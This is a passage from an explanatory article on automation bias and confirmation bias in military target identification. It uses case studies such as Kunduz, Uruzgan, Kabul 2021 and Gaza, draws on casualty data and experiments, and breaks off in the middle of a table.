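# Automation bias and the misidentification of targets in military decisions

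## What are target identification and automation bias?

Target identification is the part of a military decision in which people work out who or what they have detected and whether they may lawfully attack it. Misidentification means mistaking a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly force for an enemy target. Bombing a real enemy position without noticing the family next door is a different failure, because the attackers identified the target correctly.

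Bad weather, poor sensors and deliberate deception can all cause misidentifications, and so can two human tendencies. People tend to see what they expect to see, and people who work with machines sometimes accept the machine's answer instead of checking for themselves. The second tendency is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Both are easier to understand after following one strike from the first sighting to the damage report.

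### One strike, step by step

Armed forces organise strikes around a "targeting cycle". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the American targeting doctrine, divides the later part of the cycle into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In targeting doctrine, a "target" is something that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. Listing a target does not settle whether anyone may attack it.

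Software can enter at nearly every step. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, shows where by following a fictional strike. Both groups criticize military AI and wrote the story to show what can go wrong, so it illustrates how the pieces fit together but isn't evidence of how often they fail. The soldiers in it use a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and offers analyses or recommendations that a person may accept or reject.

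The strike begins with detection. Algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in one month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then logs every phone that enters the area. Software intercepts a text from one phone and translates it as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, so no one checks the translation. This is the find step in the American scheme. Staff can pass such a detection on for quick action, refer it for slower planning, keep watching, or drop it, sometimes by adding the site to a no-strike list.

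Identification comes next, in the step that the doctrine calls "fix". Staff focus sensors on the candidate to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They seek "positive identification", which can rest on anything from direct sight to electronic signals and the transponders that distinguish friend from foe. In the story, software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo, and a scoring system rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the lowest score at which it classes someone as a member. Meanwhile, sensors keep the target in view (the "track" step), and if they lose it, staff usually have to fix it again.

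Then a person reviews the machine's answer. In Christo's case, an analyst has three minutes to do this. The evidence includes social media posts that software has translated and labelled, six calls to members of the opposing army, and camera footage that places him near one of its bases three times. The analyst reviews only part of it before confirming the score. Command approves and sends a surveillance drone, whose software picks out trucks, crates and four figures it classifies as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. Armed forces have treated that label, which covers men and older boys, as a sign that someone is a fighter, though it has no such meaning in law. The analyst concludes that the crates hold military equipment linked to recent attacks and urges a strike before the convoy leaves.

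Approval happens in the target step. Operations staff check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to anything nearby and choose a weapon. Someone with the required authority then decides whether to approve the target. Much of civilian harm mitigation (the staff, procedures and analysis meant to foresee and reduce injury to civilians) has to happen by this point, and Blanchard and Bruun note suggestions that software could help with it, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.

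In the next stage, the attack, the crew receives the order and should keep checking the target's identity until the weapon lands. How much a person does at this stage can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it without the operator.

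The last step is assessment, where software can help compile the damage report. The first look covers only whether the weapon hit and what condition the target is in, so a perfectly executed strike on the wrong people can pass.

Christo's case is one of dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that they find within minutes or hours, usually inside the current 24-hour period of operations. In deliberate targeting, staff select and review the target in advance and either schedule the attack or hold it on call. Both follow the same steps, but for a planned target the steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, while for a target of opportunity forces make the decision as they carry them out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may go through the steps with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process", which leaves less time for checking.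 A weakness of deliberate targeting is that the situation can change between the review and the attack.

### The rule of distinction

The law of war permits attacks on enemy combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. Military objectives are, roughly, objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite advantage. The law protects other people and objects from direct attack, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Lawyers call this the rule of distinction.

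Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Pentagon reversed that position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then its General Counsel, said in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that under the new text decision-makers have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, though they may still act quickly on a good-faith reading of that information.

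So Christo is presumed to be a civilian unless the evidence shows otherwise.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms that automation bias usually takes. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when software labels a farmer's irrigation pipes a rocket launcher and an officer approves the strike. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer sees no warning beside a building on the map, assumes it has been cleared as a target, and never opens this week's images, which show ambulances at the door.

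People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice although it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example. On their reading, the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead and shot it down.

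Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or interpreting evidence so that it fits what one already believes, and it can occur without any machine. An analyst who has heard that fighters use a certain house may mistake a digging tool on a man's shoulder for a rifle, without watching long enough to see him dig with it. Scenario fulfilment is a closely related bias in which people perceive events as the steps of an attack they have been led to expect. A ship's crew warned of an air raid may read an aircraft's ordinary change of course as the start of its attack run.

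Kahn and colleagues sorted errors involving a machine's advice into simple categories in their experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
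| **Machine is wrong** | Commission error | Correct rejection |

Only the lower left cell is a commission error, because a commission error requires both bad advice and a person who acts on it. Following good advice does no harm, even if the person does so lazily, and any mistake a person makes after rejecting advice is their own. The table omits omission errors because in those cases the machine gave no advice to accept or reject, and the West Point design could not measure them.

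The table sorts decisions by outcome, which doesn't always show how much someone relies on the machine. A reviewer who approves everything unread is relying on it too much, but makes no commission errors until the machine is wrong. Someone who follows a system with an excellent record, and has no way to check it, may also make a commission error without relying on it too much. The experimenters label the whole cell "automation bias", which would be too hasty in general, but they guarded against the problem by counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by eye, and only cases in which someone dropped their own first answer for the algorithm's wrong one. They concede that the aversion label is less strict, since a person may reject good advice because they are confident in their first answer, not because they particularly distrust machines.

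The cells also don't determine who gets hurt. Following a wrong "friendly" label is a commission error too, but it spares an enemy. Rejecting a correct "civilian" label can lead an operator to shoot down an airliner full of people.

How often a reviewer faces bad advice depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the observed people or objects that really are enemy targets. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has ten fighters, and software marks nine of them as targets but also marks 5 percent of the civilians. Its list will contain nine hits (real targets correctly judged) and about fifty false alarms (non-targets judged to be targets). Although the software is right about 95 percent of the town, a reviewer who approves every name on its list is wrong about five times in six.

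### Three things that are not automation bias

Automation bias is different from a fault in the machine. Kahn and colleagues (2024) cite the British Post Office scandal, in which a defective accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The bias lay in the people who found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. Better software would fix the defect but not the bias. With decision-support systems, harm usually requires both, since, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false identification hurts someone only when a person acts on it.

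Stale data can also cause misidentification. Suppose a barracks became a clinic two years ago but the database still lists it as a barracks. The software works as designed when it retrieves that entry. The officer who approves the strike is probably showing automation bias if recent images were easily available and there was time to open them, but not if the old entry was all that anyone had. To catch such errors, American doctrine calls for staff to confirm, before they carry out a planned strike, that the target still matters and is where they think it is.

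The last is an order to rely on the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues argue in the West Point paper that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not the operator's psychology. Christo's army made two decisions of this kind, the threshold of seven and the three-minute limit. In practice, orders and automation bias can be hard to separate, because a short enough deadline leaves an analyst little time to do anything but defer.

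It is impossible to tell from the wreckage which of these was involved. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that four and a half months after American forces bombed a school at Minab in Iran on 28 February 2026, killing at least 157 people, the Department of Defense had issued no official statement.

### How expectation reaches the machine

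An analyst's expectations and automation bias often lead to the same error, so neither can be relied on to correct the other. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in observations printed with Arthur Holland Michel's report in its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, warns that people over-rely on a machine's output "especially if the output fits with the users' expectations". An analyst who would check a surprising answer again may not do so when the answer is the one they expected.

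The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the expectation can enter the system long before the analyst sees a score. People choose which building to watch and whose phones to log. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists that software builds by comparing a person's daily movements with those of other *suspected* targets, so earlier human suspicions become the standard for new ones. Assumptions can also affect the output. The ICRC is concerned that such systems may worsen known biases about people of a certain age and gender, or about those who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers. When "military-aged males" appears on the screen over four people loading crates, part of the judgment has already been made for the analyst, and an analyst who already believes that young men near that building are fighters will see no reason to question the label.

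This affects how many errors a human check can catch. In the invented town, a reviewer who judged each of the fifty wrongly marked civilians independently might clear most of them. A reviewer who relied on the same traits as the software to identify fighters would remove the grandmothers but approve the young men as targets.

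## How often are civilians mistaken for fighters, and what expectations lie behind it?

In Afghanistan, American forces mistook civilians for fighters about as often as they hit a real target and harmed people nearby. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in that war to misidentification. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) gives the same share for incidents rather than casualties. Both figures are round numbers, and they don't corroborate each other because both come from CNA's reviews.

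Between 2006 and 2008, US and international forces tried to reduce civilian harm, but incidents kept rising. Commanders had assumed that their forces were attacking the right targets and harming bystanders. Lewis and Ilachinski think the measures failed because, about half the time, forces had instead mistaken civilians for the enemy. More accurate bombs can protect people near a target, but not civilians who are mistaken for the target.

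Some of these errors are misperceptions, in which soldiers misread a person's appearance or behaviour. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Fighters had attacked the post every day of the previous week. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. According to CNA, the girls had been cutting grass with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry it.

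Other errors are misassociations, in which people attach correct information to the wrong person or place. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) uses military investigations to reconstruct one made by the crew of an American gunship over Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The crew was looking for a large building from which the Taliban were firing. Defensive manoeuvres had made the targeting system less accurate, and it pointed at an empty field, so the crew searched nearby and settled on a compound 300 metres away. One crew member then pointed the sensors at the original coordinates again and found the correct building. The crew asked the ground force to describe the target and was told that it was a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. They discussed whether the covered entrance of the first compound counted as arch-shaped, and decided that it did. They attacked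 that compound, which was a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, and killed 42 people.

### Why the Pentagon's own count is so much lower

Misidentification was a factor in a much smaller share of cases in the American records of the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, a *New York Times* reporter, sued for the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from September 2014 to January 2018, and visited the sites of about a hundred strikes. The military accepted a report as credible if its assessors thought civilian casualties were more likely than not. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that misidentification was a factor in only 4 percent of these credible cases. At the sites the *Times* visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents.

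| Factor in the harm | Share of cases the military accepted | Share of casualties in those cases | Share of casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | – | nearly a third |
| Civilians nobody had detected | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions | – | nearly a third | half |
| Someone entered the frame after launch | more than half | 10% | – |

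The last column adds up to more than 100 percent because a single strike can go wrong in several ways. Hathaway and Khan apply the "nearly a third" figure for misidentification to incidents that the military had deemed credible, which is not quite the same set as the sites visited.

The columns differ because some errors kill many more people at a time than others. Someone who enters the frame after launch is usually one man on a road, such as the man with a cart whom shrapnel killed in March 2017. If such cases make up half of the total and a tenth of the casualties, each one hurts about a ninth as many people as the average of the other cases. Misidentification hurts more people per case, because an attacker who mistakes a home for a headquarters aims at the room where the family is. If the 17 percent and the "nearly a third" describe the same strikes, a misidentification hurt about 2.4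 times as many people as other incidents did. A single disaster can also change the casualty shares greatly while barely changing the incident shares. In March 2017 a strike on two snipers in Mosul's al-Jadida neighbourhood set off explosives in the building and killed 105 civilians, but it counts as one case.

Much of the gap between 4 and 17 percent probably comes from how the military investigated. Its assessors relied almost entirely on video, often only seconds or minutes long, that crews had recorded to check whether the weapon worked. In more than 1,300 records, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which officials visited the site and one other in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses. Assessors can easily see people enter the frame on video, but they are likely to miss misidentifications because a man whom the crew took for a fighter usually looks the same on the recording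 as he did during the strike.

Video of a November 2016 strike near Mosul University showed a fire truck pulling up and three men near the target. The assessor who reviewed the strike wrote that even if someone had been hurt, there was too little information to tell whether the men were combatants or civilians. A senior officer told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" that you had misidentified a target.

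Classifying the dead after a strike can also hide errors. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, Central Command (the US headquarters for the Middle East) counted sixteen dead fighters and four dead civilians. It declined to classify another sixty people as civilians, partly because, it said, women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms.

The sample of visited sites may be biased in the opposite direction, because reporters are more likely to find witnesses to strikes that killed many people. This would inflate the share of the deadliest kinds of error. Still, the *Times* verified nearly twice as many casualties as the military had acknowledged, and found that 62 percent of incidents in its ground sample had killed or injured children, compared with 27 percent in the military's records.

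Differences in how easily errors could be discovered partly explain the gap between the Afghan figure of one half and the Iraqi figure of 4 percent. In Afghanistan, many errors came from soldiers on the ground, who could learn the truth from neighbours or local police, as the soldiers in Kunar did within an hour. In Mosul and Raqqa, aircraft hit buildings that almost no American would ever enter. Both figures cover only strikes that harmed civilians, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an identification is wrong.

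### From a tip to a target

A strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015 killed four civilians and injured two. It shows how an expectation can turn into an identification. Analysts came to believe that the Islamic State controlled the site and called it a "Joint Coordination Center". They saw up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for arriving vehicles. Once the site had that name, this could be read as "access control", although it would be ordinary at any other villa.

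Nobody outside the villa carried a weapon, but the analysts did not find this unusual because the Islamic State often kept its weapons out of sight. They had also seen no women or domestic activity, and took this as a sign that no family lived there. Reviewers later conceded that more video might have shown both. They had no recording to check because of an equipment error.

Finally, errors arise when staff pass on a target's label without the doubts attached to it. In March 2017, aircraft bombed a "headquarters" in Tabqa, Syria, based on one report, almost six months old, that an Islamic State security chief had frequented the place. The file included a warning that there was no surveillance video. Staff still recorded that the group had exclusive use of the building, and that claim was later used to justify removing it from a no-strike list. An officer who reads "headquarters, exclusive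 use" may not know that the description rests on a single report.

Besides confirmation bias, psychologists have names for two other parts of this process. Anchoring means adjusting an initial estimate too little as new information comes in. Availability bias means judging something more likely because an example comes easily to mind. In Articles of War's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, Krebs applies availability bias to the case of the Al-Samouni house in Gaza, where Israeli fire killed 21 civilians in January 2009. A grainy drone image showed five men holding firewood, which viewers mistook for rocket-propelled grenades. Palestinian fighters had used such grenades in the preceding days, so the weapon was fresh in the viewers' minds. In her longer article, Krebs adds that Israeli soldiers on the ground had earlier directed local people to gather in that house, and that this information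 was available but apparently did not affect the decision.

An attack can seem to confirm the mistaken identification that led to it. In November 2016, an American task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and judged that they contained ammonium nitrate. The task force hit a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which seemed to confirm that the truck carried explosives, and commanders approved strikes on three buildings. Reviewers later concluded that there had been no secondary explosions. The blast had reflected off a building close to the truck. The suspected factory was more likely a cotton gin, and one of the people running away was a child.

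Pilots can misidentify people on the ground without having a low opinion of them. Near Basra in 2003, American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that friendly forces displayed to identify themselves. Their controller told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected to find, and killed a British soldier.

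### Uruzgan, February 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and its Afghan partners were waiting for daylight to begin a search in western Uruzgan province when they received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving south toward the team and assumed they belonged to the attackers.

The crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. According to CNA, the vehicles changed direction several times, were joined by a pickup truck, and stopped so that the passengers could pray. By the end they had moved about 12 kilometres away from the team. A person who had heard no warning would probably have stopped suspecting an attack by then.

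In the transcript of the crew's conversations, which the *Los Angeles Times* published in 2011, a crew member treats the prayer as a sign that the people they are watching are Taliban. But prayer before dawn is an ordinary duty for observant Muslims, so in rural Afghanistan it hardly distinguishes fighters from anyone else. The crew also saw a large group of adults, apparently men, moving together in the dark. That is consistent with an armed force, but civilians also have good reason to travel in convoy through a dangerous district, where breaking down alone is risky.

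Age caused the most argument. Specialists watching the same video from elsewhere reported children, but their reports could reach the team on the ground only through the Predator crew, whose descriptions were more aggressive overall. CNA writes that the ground forces didn't know the specialists had reported children. The transcript is less clear. Crew members objected to the word "children", the discussion moved toward adolescents, and someone remarked that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. The report of children was a reason to stop, but after passing through several people it had become a description of a young fighter, although no one had seen a child hold a weapon.

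Helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at the people around them. They stopped when the pilots saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes typical of women in Afghanistan. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew, among other failures.

### Kabul, August 2021

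The Kabul strike suggests that more surveillance does not always prevent misidentification. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, ISIS-K (the Islamic State's Afghan branch) carried out a deadly attack on the city's airport. Intelligence reports then warned of another attack using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On 29 August, drone operators saw a white Corolla go to a compound that they associated with ISIS-K, and they followed it with several drones for about eight hours.

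The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer who worked for an American aid organisation. Using the parts of Central Command's investigation that the government released in 2023, Krebs describes how analysts interpreted his day.

| What analysts saw | How they read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| He made many stops, and men got in and out | An ISIS-K driver avoiding cameras before an attack | An aid worker on his rounds |
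| Men loaded heavy items carefully | Explosives | Water containers |
| There was a motorcycle nearby | The second vehicle in the warning | A motorcycle |
| Someone shut a gate behind the car, and people came up to it | Accomplices at a staging site | A man arriving home |

Without the warning, nothing in the table would worry anyone. The tip led the analysts to suspect the car and then the driver's behaviour, which in turn seemed to confirm the tip. Eight hours of video gave them more ordinary acts to interpret, but few could have distinguished a bomber from a man at work. Checking the number plate or the driver's name might have done so, but Krebs found no information about any attempt to check either.

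Two pieces of contrary evidence arrived near the end. After commanders had approved the strike, a new report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day. This removed the urgency, but those involved went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Air Force's investigation, also told reporters that the video showed one child at the house about two minutes before launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss for someone who wasn't looking for one. He may well be right, and that is the problem, because those watching were looking for a bomber. Trees and a roof overhang also blocked part of the view. One analyst noticed movement from the house but had no time to react.

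The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The American military first called it righteous. Central Command's investigators attributed the error to confirmation bias but called it "unavoidable given the circumstances", and the Air Force inquiry found no breach of law. Krebs objects that the circumstances included a choice to depend so heavily on overhead imagery. She seems right about the missing checks, but the pressure on the analysts also matters. They had just seen what a missed attack could do, and one recalled that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily".

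### The hostages and the aid convoy

Even people who try hard to show that they are harmless can be mistaken for a threat. On 15 December 2023, soldiers in Gaza City's Shuja'iyya district shot three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men were shirtless, which showed that they wore no explosives, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. The Israeli military's inquiry found that a soldier took them for a threat and opened fire, killing two. The third fled into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the soldiers to hold their fire, but some did not hear the order over the noise of a tank and killed the man when he came out.

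The troops expected deception. In the days before, soldiers had seen signs on a building asking for help and mentioning hostages, and had suspected a trap. The suspicion had some basis, since Hamas fighters do set ambushes. But when soldiers treat a white flag, bare skin and a cry for help as possible tricks, a hostage has almost no other way to identify himself.

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen one after another, killing seven aid workers. The military's inquiry, released four days later, found that drone operators had earlier seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and then a second gunman. When the charity's cars left the warehouse, a commander assumed the gunmen were inside. An operator thought a passenger was carrying a rifle, but it was probably a bag. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but it was not visible on the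 drone's camera in the dark. The charity had coordinated its movements with the military, but the people directing the strike did not have those details.

In this case, the initial observation of armed men with the convoy was correct. The mistake was to assume that a man with a gun near an aid truck belonged to Hamas, and then to apply that conclusion to different people in different vehicles. Mark Binskin, a former Australian defence chief who examined the case for his government, noted that the charity had used armed local guards and thought confirmation bias had probably compounded the error.

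### What civilians are supposed to do in a war

Many of these errors come from the expectation that sensible civilians leave before the fighting starts, stay indoors at night, avoid crowds and keep away from places that have just been bombed. Some of the examples below involve failing to notice civilians near a target rather than mistaking them for fighters. The same expectation causes both errors, because it makes it hard to imagine that civilians have stayed and makes those who behave differently look like fighters.

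Lewis and Ilachinski warn against assuming that civilians have fled heavy fighting, because reviewers have confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings amid it. Leaving takes money, transport and a safe road. In Hawija, Iraq, displaced people who could not afford rent were living around an industrial district when a coalition strike on a car-bomb factory there killed as many as 70 civilians in June 2015. The planners had expected no civilian deaths. In Mosul, the coalition and its partners had told residents to shelter at home. Hathaway and Khan point out that people who follow such advice are less likely to be seen when a drone crew scans the street.

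The expectation that civilians stay indoors at night can endanger both those who are at home and those who are out. In March 2016, planners considering a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons site in west Mosul saw ten children playing nearby. They classified the children as "transient", or only passing through, and decided that bombing at night would reduce the danger. One participant in the review objected that, given local customs about where children may play, these children probably lived in or next to the compound. The strike went ahead, and the *Times* later found that it had killed 21 civilians. Bombing at night can reduce the danger to civilians at an office, but it increases the danger at a home because people are usually there. Civilians who are out at night can also be mistaken for fighters, when they may be travelling before the heat, taking a sick relative to a clinic or irrigating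 a field when their turn for the water comes.

One expectation behind these mistakes is that civilians don't gather in groups. They do gather for weddings, funerals, communal prayers and food queues, often in groups made up mostly of men. Lewis and Ilachinski studied incidents from 2009 and 2010 and found that after commanders in Afghanistan told forces in 2009 to limit air strikes on residential compounds, crews took more care with buildings but continued to strike groups of people in the open. In July 2002, an American gunship attacked a wedding party in Deh Rawud after the crew reported fire from the ground.

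People run to a bombed site to dig out their relatives, and a crew that expects civilians to stay away may take them for comrades of the dead. An April 2015 strike on an electricity substation in east Mosul killed at least 18 civilians. A student told the *Times* that his brother had rushed into the fire to rescue the wounded. Some reports have alleged that American forces bombed sites a second time to kill rescuers. Lewis and Ilachinski dispute that motive for the Afghan cases they reviewed, where crews struck again because they judged that the first attack had failed, without adequately estimating who might have arrived since. Other would-be rescuers stay away because they fear a second bomb, and a crew that sees no one come may conclude that there was nobody to rescue.

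Soldiers can also mistake a civilian's failure to obey a signal for a threat. At checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers fired on drivers who kept coming after a warning. Some drivers could not see the soldiers' waving because of the dust. Others thought a green warning laser meant go.

### Sex, age, dress and disability

When behaviour is ambiguous, viewers rely on what kind of person they think they see, and the label "military-aged male" makes this more likely. Sarah Shoker argues in *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) that American forces used the category to sort people by risk, which weakened the protection that men and boys should have had as civilians. An officer who hears the label may picture fighters even if the analyst meant it as a neutral description.

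Charli Carpenter's *"Innocent Women and Children"* (2006) describes how governments and aid agencies treated "women and children" as almost a synonym for civilians. In the Bosnian war, this led to evacuations that gave priority to women and young children, although men and older boys ran the greatest risk of execution. Assuming that women are harmless and that men are dangerous both use sex to judge who is a fighter. Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that the check on targets proposed by software in Gaza was often little more than confirming that the person was a man.

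Being female protects civilians from being mistaken for fighters only if the viewer can tell they are female. In Kunar, viewers took girls for men because they saw no headscarves, and then took the supposed men for fighters. In Uruzgan, the attackers stopped when they saw bright clothing that suggested women were present, but the missiles had already hit.

Age is even harder to judge. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators saw figures running into what they believed was a fenced Hamas compound at Gaza's harbour, where, according to intelligence, fighters would meet. Missiles killed four boys from the Bakr family, aged ten and eleven, and injured four other children. The second missile killed three of the boys as they ran away. A naval intelligence officer later insisted that children and men run differently and said he had felt that the figures were adults. Krebs observes that the only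 visible sign investigators mentioned was that the figures moved swiftly. Children often run on beaches, and people of any age run when a missile lands beside them.

Sometimes viewers don't recognise a child as a person at all. Before a 2015 strike on a fighting position in Ramadi, analysts noted someone dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers later decided that the object was a person whose small size was consistent with a child's.

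Disability can make civilians behave in ways that soldiers learn to see as threatening. CNA reports several cases in Afghanistan in which soldiers killed people who seemed to threaten them and later learned that those people were mentally ill or impaired. It cites these cases to dispute the belief that a human decision-maker would surely notice such a condition. A person in a psychotic episode may walk toward armed men, and a deaf person may not respond to a shouted order. A soldier with a few seconds to decide cannot easily distinguish either from an attacker who is prepared to die.

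### What a camera overhead cannot show

Forces misidentify some civilians because they cannot see them well enough to judge who they are. Journalists on the Gaza beach could easily see that the boys were children. According to the Israeli government, the forces using the aerial camera could not have known this, and a military expert who reviewed the footage agreed that it was very difficult to tell. If so, the camera was poorly suited to showing whether the boys were children, and Krebs asks why the forces made it their main precaution.

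Aerial video usually has no sound, so nobody hears a child's voice or the language people are speaking. It doesn't show what is under a roof. Infrared sensors work in the dark but do not show colour, which is one reason the crew over Kunduz did not recognise the hospital's red symbol. Zooming in shows the suspects more clearly but shows less of their surroundings. On the beach, the team reported three or four figures and had not been paying attention to the four children who were injured.

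Video is also more persuasive than a written message. Krebs cites a simulation by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which nearly all participants missed important changes that other sources reported but the live video did not show. This resembles the late intelligence report in Kabul. Krebs does not claim that forces would choose targets better without cameras. Her four cases are all known errors, chosen partly because information about them was available, so they show how aerial video can mislead but not how often it does.

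The usual remedy is a "pattern of life" study, in which analysts watch a place for some time to learn what is normal there. It would have helped with the gates and the evening crowds. But analysts can miss whatever happens when they aren't watching, and Lewis and Ilachinski note that these studies tend to include the known locations of threats but not of civilians or aid groups. An analyst whose map shows only enemy sites will tend to notice every visit to one, and may not know that there is a clinic on the same street.

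### When a cue is worth something

In soldiers' defense, fighters in Afghanistan wore no uniforms and hid among the population, as did some of Saddam Hussein's irregular forces in Iraq in 2003. A soldier who waits for certainty may be killed, or may let someone else be killed. Some cues do work. American forces found it easier to identify the regular Iraqi army in 2003 because its soldiers mostly wore uniforms, used military equipment and stayed away from civilian areas.

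But disguise is a reason to trust ordinary cues less. The more closely fighters imitate civilians, the less an observer can learn from any everyday act. The point about hidden weapons in Mosul was partly reasonable. If the Islamic State usually concealed its guns, seeing none at the villa was only weak evidence against its presence. But it could not be evidence for its presence, because if seeing a rifle would have made the analysts more suspicious, seeing none should have made them at least slightly less so.

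The chance that someone showing a suspicious cue is a fighter depends on how much more often fighters show it than civilians do, and on how many civilians there are to show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 10,000 white Corollas and one belongs to a bomber. On a given day, the bomber's car stops at a suspect compound, and so does one in 200 of the innocent Corollas. That makes about 50 innocent cars and one guilty one, so a white Corolla at the compound has roughly a 2 percent chance of being the bomber's. Suppose the driver then loads something heavy with great care. If nine in ten bombers would do that, but so would half of the innocent drivers, the chance rises to only about 3.5 percent. Two more signs of equal strength would bring it to about 10 percent.

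Even that overstates the evidence, because it treats the signs as independent. A man who delivers supplies makes many stops, carries passengers and loads heavy containers as part of the same job, so these shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. A number plate that matched the warning would be much stronger evidence than another hour of watching him drive, because hardly any innocent driver's car would have it.

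So a valid cue has to be common among fighters and rare among civilians in that district, at that hour and in that season. A shape like a sickle slung over a shoulder might be a good cue for a rifle where nobody cuts grass. The viewer also has to be able to see the cue reliably with the sensor in use, which was not possible with the ages of the boys on the beach. Finally, the cue has to add to what the viewer already knows.

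Analysts can learn whether a cue meets these conditions only if someone tells them how their identifications turned out. In the war against the Islamic State, they rarely found out. Just under 12 percent of the cases the military accepted led to a full investigation. The reviewers of the cotton-gin strike recommended against a full investigation because it would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned".

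## What do experiments show about who is taken for an enemy?

Experimenters can test whether people judge the same man differently when told different things about him, because they control what each viewer hears and know who is really armed. The records of a strike can't show what the analysts would have decided if they had heard something different. However, most of the people in these experiments are civilians at a screen, and their mistakes don't kill anyone.

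### The unknown person in the farmhouse

In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) gave 464 American adults a story about a US pilot in Iraq. The pilot has found an Islamic State fighter, known for making chemical weapons, in a farmhouse with a second person. He can fire a missile that will kill both, or let both live. Each participant read one of seven descriptions of the second person and said whether the pilot should fire.

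When the second person was another Islamic State soldier, 78 percent of participants wanted the pilot to fire. The figure was 54 percent for a Muslim extremist who agreed with the group, 32 percent for a farmer who profited from the war, and 24 percent for an innocent farmer. When the description gave no information about the person, 58.5 percent wanted the pilot to fire. These participants rated the unknown person as more deserving of death than the extremist, but less so than the soldier.

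Participants may want the pilot to fire even if they take the stranger for a civilian, because they think that stopping a maker of chemical weapons is worth the stranger's life. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020, 18 of the 37 people who read about the stranger wanted the pilot to fire. Eight of the 18 justified firing by the greater good, and only five wrote that the stranger was probably an enemy too. In later rounds, the researchers therefore asked participants directly whether the stranger belonged to the enemy.

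| Participants | Number | Said he was an enemy | Average estimate of the chance |
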